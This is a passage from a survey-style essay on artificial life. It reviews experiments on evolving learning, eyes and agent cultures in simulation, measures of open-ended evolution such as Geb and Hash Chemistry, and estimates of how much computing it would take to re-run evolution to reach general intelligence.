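In PolyWorld, the experimenter wrote the learning rule. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether learning itself would evolve. The experiments used Avida and started from an ancestor that could neither sense nor move. Apart from one instruction that made it reproduce, its instructions did nothing. Mutations could add instructions for arithmetic, logic and memory, as well as for sensing the current square, turning 45 degrees to either side, and stepping forward or back.

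Each organism began life at the start of a winding trail of nutrients, on one of four trails chosen at random. Every square contained a number. The numbers for "straight ahead" and "empty" never changed, so a genome could contain the right response to them. The numbers for "turn right" and "turn left" were different for every organism, and stayed the same throughout its life. No organism could inherit their meaning. The score for a trail was:

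score = (nutrient squares visited − steps onto empty squares) / nutrient squares in the trail

Only the first visit to a nutrient square counted toward an organism's score. An organism that completed a trail of 100 nutrient squares but stepped off it ten times would score 90%. Organisms could not sense their scores, but the higher the score, the faster their offspring ran and reproduced.

Suppose that 37 means "right" and 82 means "left" for a particular organism. If it cannot learn, it might always try turning right first. This keeps it on the trail when it senses a 37. When it senses an 82, it steps onto an empty square, steps back and turns left, and it repeats this mistake at every left turn for the rest of its life. Pontes and colleagues call this strategy error recovery. An organism that can learn makes the mistake once, stores the 82 in memory, and turns left the next time it senses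 that number.

| Strategy | What the organism does | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Path predicting | Follows a sequence of moves that matches the start of the trail | 7–14% |
| Searching, combined with other strategies | Makes several moves to find the trail again after leaving it | 48–60% |
| Error recovery | Corrects each wrong turn but learns nothing from it | 78–84% |
| Imprinting | Learns the turn signals once and cannot revise them | 97–99% |
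| Relearning | Learns the turn signals and revises them if they change | 97–99% |

The last two scores are for trails where the signals keep their meaning. If "left" and "right" swap numbers partway along the trail, imprinting scores only 87–92%, while relearning still scores 95–97%.

### What had to evolve first

Pontes and colleagues ran the first experiment in four environments, which differed in how predictable the first turns were. They used 50 populations in each and examined the most common organism at the end.

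| Start of the trail | Populations that finished the trail | Finished it by learning |
|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 |
| First turn always left, second always right | 13 | 5 |
| Number of straight squares before the first turn predicts the first two turns | 23 | 3 |
| First two turns unpredictable | 0 | 0 |

Learning would have been useful in all four environments, but where the first turns were unpredictable, no organism got past the first turn or scored above 4%. An organism has to be able to move, sense and turn before it can benefit from learning. When the first turns are predictable, evolution can build these abilities one at a time, because even a fixed sequence of moves earns a partial score.

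Pontes and colleagues traced the ancestry of 21 learning populations from their two experiments. In all of them, the ability to move evolved first, then sensing, then reflexes for following the trail, and finally learning. In the lineages that learned by stepping off the trail, error recovery always evolved before learning.

In one lineage, the last step was a single mutation that made the program store the current number in memory after it corrected a wrong turn. This turned error recovery into relearning and raised the score from 81% to 98%. The lineage already had code for storing a number, but it had done nothing useful for many generations. EQU appeared in much the same way in Lenski and colleagues' experiment.

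In a second experiment, with 900 populations, the numbers for left and right swapped about 85% of the way along each trail. Eighteen populations evolved some ability to relearn the swapped numbers. In ten of these, organisms could relearn any number of times and on any trail, even when new numbers replaced the old ones. Their ancestors had met only one swap per lifetime, so the ability went beyond what had been selected for.

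### Why learning was rare

Organisms reached the end of the trail by learning in 11 of the 150 populations with a predictable start (7%). Relearning evolved in only 2% of the populations in the second experiment. Pontes and colleagues got similar results when they cut each organism's memory from 26 numbers to two, the minimum for the task, so the amount of memory was not the obstacle. They suspect that recovering from mistakes without learning from them was often good enough. A learner makes fewer mistakes, but its program may be longer, which makes it slower to run and easier for mutations to damage. A fast organism that keeps repeating its mistakes can therefore sometimes reproduce sooner.

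Evolution usually produced a reflex on these trails, although a person looking at them would say that they call for learning. This matters more for the larger proposal than the low percentages do. To get learning more often, an experimenter would have to penalize the reflex more heavily or make mistakes more harmful, and would need to know in advance which simple solutions to block.

These populations reached the fourth stage. Evolution produced the learning, but the experimenters supplied the score, the senses and a ready-made way to reproduce. When Pontes and colleagues removed the ready-made instruction for stepping back, many populations still completed the trail by combining other moves to the same effect.

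Pontes and colleagues note that evolution needs fewer steps to produce learning in neural networks than in Avida's basic instructions, because networks are naturally suited to forming associations. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved small networks that learn which smells belong to edible food. Learning may not require a brain, though. *Provenance of life* (Bartlett and Louapre, 2022) presents simulated chemical agents that learn to associate with a feature of their environment. This shows that learning in an artificial chemistry is possible in principle, but not how often evolution would find such agents.

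### Eyes that evolve for a task

In December 2025, researchers at MIT, Rice University and Lund University published a study of evolving eyes in *Science Advances*. According to heise online's *AI Simulates Evolution*, the eyes arose "without external specifications", and Lund University announced that artificial organisms had developed functioning vision "on their own". The study itself, by Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, describes something much more limited. The team supplied:

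- a body, which was a single moving point with a direction and a forward speed
- a genome with separate genes for the position and resolution of the eyes, for their optics and for the neural network
- a standard learning algorithm
- a reward for each task

Tiwary and colleagues say openly that they coded the desired function and let evolution find the form. In the Navigation task, agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. The reward at each moment was:

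reward = *λ* × (*d* now − *d* one step earlier) + *w<sub>g</sub>* + *w<sub>c</sub>*

Here *d* is the distance from the starting point, *λ* is a scaling factor, *w<sub>g</sub>* is a bonus for reaching the end and *w<sub>c</sub>* is a penalty for touching a wall. In the Detection task, agents had to find food among similar-looking spheres of poison. They were rewarded for getting closer to the food, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for touching poison.

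Evolution alternated with learning. In each generation, every agent started with an untrained network and practised the task for up to a million steps. Its fitness was then its average reward over six test episodes, and the fittest genomes were used to produce the next generation. The genome specified the eyes and the size of the network, but not what the agent had learned. An eye could therefore spread only if agents learned to use it well. This is related to the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a behaviour affects which genes selection favours.

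Both tasks began with a single eye that had one light receptor. After 50 generations, the eyes looked very different.

| Task | Eyes | Receptors per eye | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 7 | 4 | Spread widely around the body |
| Detection | 2 | 225 | Facing forward |

An agent in a maze needs a rough view of a wide area, while one looking for food needs fine detail. The Detection eyes resemble those of animals with camera-type eyes. The Navigation agents first evolved many eyes with one receptor each, like an insect's compound eye, but from about generation 15 they moved to fewer eyes with more receptors. These later eyes resemble the unusual eyes of the Strepsiptera, an obscure insect order. ECOticias quotes Dan-Eric Nilsson, one of the researchers, as claiming "the same results as in real life". That claim is too strong for the Navigation eyes. Tiwary and colleagues suggest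 that these differ from ordinary compound eyes because the simulation left out some of the effects that make compound eyes successful.

### The value of a lens

Tiwary and colleagues then kept the number and position of the Detection eyes fixed and let only pupil size evolve. A narrower pupil gives a sharper image but lets in less light, which makes the image darker and noisier. The pupils shrank until the eyes were almost pinholes, and performance levelled off, with the agents finding the food only occasionally, by chance.

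After 30 generations, evolution could also change the shape and refractive index of a transparent element in front of the receptors. At first, random shapes made vision worse. By generation 50 the elements were slightly convex, and later they became proper lenses behind wide pupils, which made the image both bright and sharp. By generation 130, agents found the food reliably.

Tiwary and colleagues did not reward lenses or image quality directly, so this is a good demonstration that a lens can evolve because it helps with behaviour. But the pinhole eyes could not evolve one until the researchers added genes for bending light. In an animal, a lens has to form from existing tissue, a step the researchers deliberately left out.

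Giving the agents larger networks improved their performance only if their eyes also became sharper, because a larger network can't recover details that the eye never captured. Remembering more past images could partly make up for a smaller network.

The agents rely on memory and learning, as the fourth stage requires, but neither evolved. The programmers took the learning algorithm from AI research and provided the memory, which was a store of recent images. The study is therefore only weak evidence about how minds evolve, though it is strong evidence about how eyes do.

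### Agents with robots

Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) deliberately leave chemistry, the evolution of bodies and the basic control of movement out of *JaxLife*. They argue that a full simulation of Earth would take far too much computation, so anyone who wants to evolve intelligence has to decide what to omit. They think people are set apart by cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from others and adds to the shared knowledge. They want a world in which agents could eventually develop technology and even mathematics.

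The world is a grid of land that produces energy. Agents eat, move, send messages, and can spend energy to make the land more fertile. They all have the same body. Each has a neural network whose connections stay fixed for life, but a built-in memory lets the agent respond differently to the same situation at different times. There is no fitness function, and any agent with enough energy can reproduce. Its child inherits the network with small random changes.

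Lu and colleagues also supplied robots, which use no energy and take several actions for every one an agent takes. A message to a robot changes its program. To show what the robots can do, the experimenters programmed some by hand to fertilise large areas, patrol a line, carry agents or pass a signal across the map. They also arranged a row of robots to run Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Given unlimited space, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so the robots can too.

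The agents evolved much simpler behaviour. In runs with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents made diagonal stripes of land more fertile and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same stripes and helped to produce food. Energy use rose sharply, but the pattern later collapsed and energy use fell again. Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use, which is fair if the emphasis is on "rudimentary". Any message reprograms a robot, so selection can preserve messages that happen to have useful effects even if no agent understands what a robot is for.

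The evidence for communication is weaker still. Lu and colleagues measured how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity rose gradually in most runs, but that doesn't show the messages contained useful information, because an agent can also be sensitive to noise. With 256 agents, sensitivity stayed near zero, perhaps because there were too many random messages to be worth attending to.

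With too few agents, no meaningful patterns formed, and the stripes appeared only in larger populations. But a population of 256 agents repeatedly used a great deal of energy and then crashed after exhausting its main source of food. Outcomes also varied widely with the starting conditions. Lu and colleagues think longer and larger runs would be worthwhile, but in the runs they report, no generation visibly built on the knowledge of an earlier one.

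*OpenLife* (2026) uses large language models as its agents. It describes them rewriting their identities, adapting to a hostile environment and forming social relationships. These agents have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them abilities that JaxLife's agents would have to evolve, so their behaviour is not evidence of what evolution can produce from a simpler start.

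### How far this is from a bee

The ten Avida populations that could keep relearning are probably the best example of evolved learning among these organisms. On their narrow task, they learn a signal from one mistake, where some animals would need more attempts, and they revise what they learned as often as necessary.

The trail task was inspired by experiments in which honeybees learned to use visual signals to find their way through complex mazes. A bee must recognise those signals in a changing image from thousands of light receptors, while an Avida organism reads a single number from the square it occupies. The bee also uses its eyes to control its speed, avoid obstacles and follow the body movements of other bees. Tiwary and colleagues' agents come closer to real vision, but each evolved for only one task and learned with an algorithm written by people. None of these simulated organisms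 combines evolved senses, evolved learning and a varied life, as even a simple animal does.

General AI is a much more distant goal than the intelligence of a bee. A person can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and play it the same afternoon, even though playing it never helped their ancestors reproduce faster. The Avida organisms that relearned new numbers did something similar on a very small scale. They handled signals their ancestors had never met, but those signals could still only mean "left" or "right". Pontes and colleagues hoped to evolve contextual learning next, in which a signal's meaning depends on the situation, as well as the learning of rules and concepts. Both are still some way from language or long-term planning.

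Pontes (2021) later evolved control systems for virtual cyanobacteria. These systems control when a cell grows, photosynthesises and divides, based on the time of day and the cell's energy reserves and stress level. Pontes saw "promising potential" in them for evolving cognition towards general intelligence.

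## Whether evolution in these worlds keeps going

Most of the simulations described so far, from Tierra to the BFF soup, eventually stalled. Michel and colleagues note that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. A plateau is hard to spot by eye, because random mutation can keep producing visible changes after selection has stopped producing new adaptations. Researchers therefore need a way to measure novelty and complexity to find out whether any simulation has reached the third stage, in which both keep growing.

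### Counting activity

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a measure in the 1990s, based on the idea that useful things tend to last. The experimenter chooses a type of component, such as a gene or a species, and records which ones exist at each time step. A component earns one point for every step in which it exists, and its points so far are its activity. Channon (2006), in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, sets out the statistics that follow from this:

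- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Total activity is the sum of their activities.
- Mean activity is total activity divided by diversity.
- New activity adds up only the activities that fall within a chosen range, and divides the sum by diversity.

The range for new activity should exclude components that are already old and those that may have lasted only by luck. To find out how long components can last by luck, the experimenter runs a neutral copy of the world, called a shadow. Whenever an organism dies in the real run, a randomly chosen organism dies in the shadow, and whenever two organisms have a child in the real run, two randomly chosen ones have a child in the shadow. The shadow has the same mutation rate and number of births and deaths, but no selection, so anything that persists there does so by chance.

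Suppose a small world contains two genes, P and Q. P exists throughout, while Q appears at step 2 and is gone by step 4. In the shadow, no gene lasts longer than two steps, so the experimenter counts activities of 3 and 4 as new.

| Step | Activity of P | Activity of Q | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
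| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | absent | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | absent | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Q never lasts long enough to count as useful. P has lasted long enough at step 3, and by step 5 it is no longer new. If nothing else ever evolves, mean activity will keep rising forever while new activity stays at zero.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard used the long-term trends to sort evolving systems into three classes:

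| Class | New activity | Diversity and mean activity |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | zero | diversity bounded, mean activity zero |
| Bounded evolution | positive | both bounded |
| Unbounded evolution | positive | at least one grows without limit |

They put life on Earth in the unbounded class, using families in the fossil record as components. They had no shadow for comparison, but argued that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving any fossils. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it makes the test less strict for Earth than for a computer simulation. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau also tested several artificial worlds, including Tierra and John Holland's ecosystem model Echo, and that none reached the unbounded class.

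### Geb

Channon's own world, Geb, did. It is a 20-by-20 grid with room for one agent in each square. An agent can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. A neural network grown from the agent's genes controls these actions and receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. Geb has no food and no fitness function, so an agent's success depends entirely on other agents.

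The first species to dominate was always one whose members turned in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. They kept one another moving with their signals. The rebels that evolved next used these signals to turn towards their enemies. Channon found most later agents too complicated to understand.

A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. The components were the parts of genes that an agent's network used as it grew. Their diversity stayed bounded, but their mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow. New activity also stayed positive, so Geb belonged to the unbounded class.

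Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. Over millions of steps, the shadow population drifts so far from the real one that comparing them means little. Mean activity is also a poor guide, because a single everlasting gene can push it up indefinitely, as P did. He reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. The new score added a point for each gene that survived an interval in the real run but not in the shadow, and subtracted one for the reverse. He also looked at median activity. Geb passed again in most of 20 runs, although three populations effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

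Stout and Spector tried to build systems that would pass the test even though nobody would call them lifelike. They failed, and concluded that Channon's correction had made the test more robust. Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) reports that Geb was still the only artificial world to have passed the stricter version.

It is less clear what a pass proves. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the median can mislead too. If selection preserves just over half of the components unchanged, median activity grows without limit even if evolution among the rest is bounded. Activity also gives little indication of whether new things build on old ones, a distinction that *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) considers important. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley,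 2014) doubts that unbounded adaptation amounts to the explosion of complexity seen on Earth.

Geb's results are good evidence that useful genes kept appearing and lasting for millions of steps. But Channon himself considers it a significant weakness that nobody can identify the new behaviours, if there are any.

### Measures without a pass mark

Dolson and colleagues think that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has mostly been unproductive. Their toolbox, MODES, gives numbers that researchers can compare between experiments. It first discards every genome that has no descendants after a set number of generations. It then reduces the remaining genomes to the parts that matter, by replacing each instruction in turn with a blank and checking whether fitness changes. Four measurements follow:

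- Change is the number of surviving genomes that were not among the survivors at the previous checkpoint.
- Novelty is the number that have never been among the survivors before.
- Complexity is the largest number of useful instructions in any surviving genome.
- Ecology is the diversity of the surviving genomes, which is highest when many different types are equally common.

This makes a shadow unnecessary, though a few genomes will still survive the first step by chance. Dolson and colleagues also recommend fitting mathematical curves to the results, because a graph that seems to be levelling off may still be rising slowly, and one that seems to be rising may be levelling off.

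Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, take a different approach and define open-endedness through an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting what appears at time *T* after watching until an earlier time *t*. A system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

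- **Novelty:** for any fixed *t*, the error keeps reaching higher values at later times *T*.
- **Learnability:** for any fixed *T*, watching for longer reduces the error.

A clock is learnable but soon stops being novel. Random noise is not learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A library that keeps acquiring harder books might stay both novel and learnable for a reader who works through them in order.

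Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends on the observer and how much they can learn. Hughes and colleagues accept this and argue that the definition becomes objective once someone chooses the observer. Reasonable observers might still disagree, perhaps about Geb, since a human expert couldn't understand its later agents but a program that studied them for longer might. The definition also doesn't require selection or inheritance, so a system can be open-ended in this sense without evolving.

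### Are the worlds too simple?

One explanation for stalling is that organisms run out of things to adapt to. Adami's work on Tierra and the results from PolyWorld both suggested this, and Dolson and colleagues tested it more directly in Avida, using two environments. In one, programs could only get better at copying themselves. In the other, they also earned processor time for performing logic functions. The team did 30 runs for each combination of environment and population size.

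In the simpler environment, complexity rose quickly, fell as programs became more efficient, and levelled off. When programs had logic functions to learn, complexity kept rising. This is good evidence that a poor environment limits complexity. But novelty declined slowly in Avida, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find, and the list of rewarded functions was finite. A richer world probably delays the plateau, but avoiding it altogether requires a world that keeps getting richer.

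### Would more space and time help?

The computer scientist David Ackley argues that artificial life needs hardware that can grow without limit. An ordinary computer has a central processor and a fixed memory, and its software assumes that both work perfectly. Ackley wants machines made of identical tiles that communicate only with their neighbours, so that anyone can add more tiles. He calls a design "indefinitely scalable" if it can keep growing without substantial re-engineering. Some tile will always be failing in a large enough machine, so programs have to tolerate errors, as organisms do.

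Channon applied the same idea to evolution. Any simulation has an upper limit on complexity because its memory is finite, but enlarging the world may repeatedly raise that limit. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in growing its neural network. He varied the length of Geb's square world from 10 to 80 and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination.

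Enlarging only the world, or only the networks, raised the complexity of the most complex agent a little before it levelled off. When Channon enlarged both together, it kept rising. For a world of length *L* and a maximum of *m* neurons, the results closely fit this formula, in which *a* and *b* are constants:

complexity = *a* − *b* × ln(1/*L* + 1/*m*)

The smaller of *L* and *m* matters most, because it contributes the larger fraction.

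| World length | Maximum neurons | −ln(1/*L* + 1/*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.30 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.00 |
| 80 | 80 | 3.69 |
| unlimited | 20 | 3.00 |

Doubling both the size of the world and the limit on neurons adds about 0.69 every time. If the limit stayed at the original 20 neurons, even an infinitely large world would add no more than about 0.69 in total.

This is the clearest evidence here that complexity can grow steadily as an experimenter adds computing resources. But the growth is logarithmic, so each equal increase in complexity requires doubling both the length of the world and the size of the networks. If each doubling added one gene, 20 more genes would require both to be about a million times as large. Channon's runs already took years and included billions of reproductions. He thinks complexity comparable to nature's will almost certainly require a faster kind of growth.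 In a 2024 editorial, Channon et al. still describe achieving this faster growth as the most significant remaining challenge.

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites the Geb result as evidence that a lack of computing power holds artificial life back. That is true of Geb, but in Avida's simpler environment, increasing the population from 500 to 2,000 had little effect on how much the population changed.

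Geb therefore has the best claim to the third stage, since it has shown continuing novelty and, when enlarged, growing complexity. However, both results come from counting genes, and nobody has yet seen a long series of new abilities evolve in it.

### Does the way genes work set the limit?

A fixed genetic encoding could also stop evolution. Dolson and colleagues showed this with strings of 0s and 1s whose fitness depended on combinations of neighbouring digits. Complexity rose to 20 and stayed there when the strings had 20 digits, and it rose to 100 when they had 100. The limit on neurons in Geb had a similar effect when Channon enlarged the world without raising that limit.

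These experiments show, unsurprisingly, that a limit on size also limits complexity. Barricelli worried that evolution cannot change what genes mean, and lengthening a string doesn't test that. A proper test would compare two worlds that differ only in whether the rules for reading genes can evolve.

### New kinds of individual

Turney (2018) argues in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited type of evolution, but not for one that never stagnates. On Earth, individuals repeatedly merged into larger ones, as when cells joined to form animals, and these mergers gave selection new kinds of individual to act on. A simulated world where individuals cannot combine this way may therefore stagnate however long it runs.

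Hiroki Sayama, who created the evoloop, designed Hash Chemistry so that larger entities could compete with smaller ones. A hash function turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. It can therefore score a pattern of any size without anyone deciding what makes a pattern good. If a cell can be one of 1,000 types, there are 1,000 patterns of one cell, a million of two neighbouring cells and a billion of three in a row. Because there are so many more large patterns, at least one of them probably scores higher than the best small one.

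The latest version takes place on a square grid, and any group of touching cells counts as an individual. Each contest has three steps:

1. The computer picks two occupied cells at random and finds the pattern that each belongs to.
2. The hash function gives each pattern a score.
3. The computer copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other, with occasional mutations and missing cells.

Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review how the versions compare.

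| Version | What counts as an individual | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without space | A set of particles | Steady growth in size, but little diversity |
| First grid version | Nothing in particular | No meaningful adaptation or growth |
| Later grid version | A group of touching cells | Adaptation, growth and diversity |

Comparing the two grid versions suggests that larger entities evolve only if the world's rules treat them as individuals. The comparison isn't controlled, because other rules changed too. The programmer also defined individuals in advance, so no new kind of individual had to evolve, whereas one did when cells formed animals.

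Longer runs also cast doubt on the growth in pattern size. Horiguchi and Sayama ran the later grid version for 20,000 steps, ten times as long as in their other experiments. On grids up to 300 cells wide, typical patterns settled at two or three cells, though new patterns kept appearing with no clear sign of stopping.

In 50 to 70% of runs on wider grids, between 320 and 400 cells across, a single pattern could grow to tens of thousands of cells. The computer picks cells rather than patterns, so a large pattern takes part in more contests. If 10,000 cells are occupied, a pattern of two cells takes part in about 0.04% of contests, while one of 200 cells takes part in about 4%. The larger pattern therefore has more chances to copy itself and grow, which brings it into still more contests. Good scores had little to do with this growth.

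Small grids prevented runaway growth only because their edges cut off parts of growing patterns. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, so that a pattern leaving one side re-entered on the other, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including on grids only 200 cells wide. The winning pattern filled about 65% of the grid regardless of grid size.

More space therefore made the patterns much bigger because of a quirk in the sampling rule. Anyone who measured only size might have mistaken this for growing complexity. Horiguchi and Sayama call size a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity, and leave open whether such a takeover resembles the major transitions in evolution.

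### Chromaria and the missing conditions

Soros and Stanley suspect that artificial worlds stall because each lacks at least one essential condition. They propose four:

1. Individuals have to do something non-trivial before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways for others to meet that requirement.
3. Individuals determine for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
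4. Their bodies and behaviour can in principle become more complex without limit.

To test the second condition, they built Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures with evolved bodies and neural networks. Each creature is born in the centre and has one chance to "plant" itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. At first, suitable colours exist only around the borders, but planted creatures stay where they are, so later ones can plant themselves on top of them. Every creature that succeeds eventually reproduces, so there is no direct competition.

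Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions, and measured how widely the creatures' paths varied. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, so earlier creatures could not provide new places to plant.

| Border colours | Variation in normal runs | Variation in control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 1,273 | 380 |
| Magenta and blue | 1,579 | 625 |

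In every normal run, creatures spread to new places and evolved new colours, which didn't happen in any control run. However, the control makes stagnation very likely, because it leaves creatures only the original border to plant on. The measure also shows how varied the creatures' paths were, not how complex the creatures became.

A set of experiments with Hash Chemistry offers some independent support. Horiguchi and Sayama let the outcome of some contests depend on the pair of patterns involved, so that A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. The greatest number of different patterns evolved when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all contests did, patterns stayed small, probably because no pattern was reliably better than others.

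Soros later tested the first three conditions in Chromaria, and Dolson and colleagues report strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three to keep producing change and novelty. Those experiments cannot show that the conditions are enough. Its designers say Chromaria meets all four conditions, and its creatures were still looking for matching colours when the runs ended.

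## How much computing it would take

Complexity in Geb kept growing only while Channon kept enlarging both the world and the agents' networks. No theory predicts how large a simulation would have to be to produce general intelligence. Researchers usually estimate how much computing evolution did on Earth, then ask how much of it a programmer could skip.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A computer that runs at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for a year, which is about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, does about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The estimates are so rough that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

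### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only the work done by nervous systems. They start with the 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive today and give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10<sup>25</sup>. People hardly affect the result, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons altogether.

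The next input is the amount of computing needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail matters. Shulman and Bostrom imagine fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time. Multiplying these numbers gives the totals in the table.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for each neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total work (FLOP) |
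|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons simulated together | 1–10 | 10<sup>34</sup>–10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>–3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup>–10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup>–10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup>–4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

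Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a thousand times too low. To reach 10<sup>31</sup>, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, and the least demanding model they mention takes about one.

The total computation is a better number to compare with other estimates than the speed needed, because it stays the same however long the programmer takes. If the programmer took ten years instead of one, the speed needed would fall to a tenth.

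### Counting worms

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in 2020. It was part of a long report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called this estimate the evolution anchor and gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list its three inputs:

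- The first neurons appeared about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ago.
- About 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time.
- The average animal was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system does about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s.

The animals together therefore did 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP every second, which adds up to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra used worms because there are so many of them. If a human brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, today's seven or eight billion people together do slightly less computation than the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none.

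The result is close to the lowest total in the table, partly by chance. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s is about 33 per neuron, nearly as low as the least demanding model in the table. If a neuron needs 1,000 FLOP/s, Shulman and Bostrom's insects alone would perform a hundred times as much computation as Cotra's worms. So 10<sup>41</sup> is a low estimate unless crude models of neurons are good enough.

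### Who pays for the world?

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) objects that the anchor leaves out the body a brain evolves in and the environment that body lives in. He draws a comparison with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go. Its programmers had to simulate the board as well as the player, because the player would otherwise have had nothing to react to.

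Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be, so he suggests two reference points. The video game Minecraft needs a computer that runs at about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. A planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any existing supercomputer; as an example, he mentions a £1.2 billion weather computer that runs at 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. The table shows how much computing each kind of world would take to run for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

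| What the computer simulates | Total work (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| One planet's weather, on the computer Sempere mentions | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| All the neurons in the evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| A separate Minecraft world for every worm | 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> |

Ahuja and Schmidt do a similar calculation using an older weather simulation, and conclude that the surroundings would add almost nothing to 10<sup>41</sup>. That holds only if all 10<sup>21</sup> animals can share one world that is no more detailed than Minecraft or a weather forecast. A forecast can treat many square kilometres of ground as a single block, which is too coarse for simulating a worm's search for food in the soil.

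A more careful reply is to assume that the simulation uses as much computing for the surroundings as for the neurons, which only doubles the total. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so every plot of ten metres by ten gets 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, or four times what Minecraft needs. That seems ample for an animal the size of a dog or a person, but the plot would also contain 200 million worms, each with only 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s for its body and everything it touches. Whether that is enough depends on how much the small creatures matter, and nobody has a good way to decide that.

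Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the world most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as mathematical proofs or simple tournaments, and an artificial world could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Shulman and Bostrom also consider letting robots evolve in the real world, where physics doesn't have to be simulated. But the robots would run in real time, so repeating important parts of evolution might take millions of years.

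Complexity in Avida levelled off when programs had nothing to learn except copying themselves, so a simpler world may save computing only by limiting what can evolve in it. Researchers who evolve only brains can at least experiment with this trade-off. But if the organisms have to build their own bodies from the world's material, as in the full proposal, the world needs enough detail for bodies to form.

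### A limit from sunlight

Life runs almost entirely on sunlight, so the Sun limits how much computing evolution can have done. Ege Erdil used this to make another estimate, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and this minimum rises with temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, the budget would pay for about 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

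- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Evolution uses only a hundredth to a thousandth of Earth's energy.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3, which costs another factor of 100.

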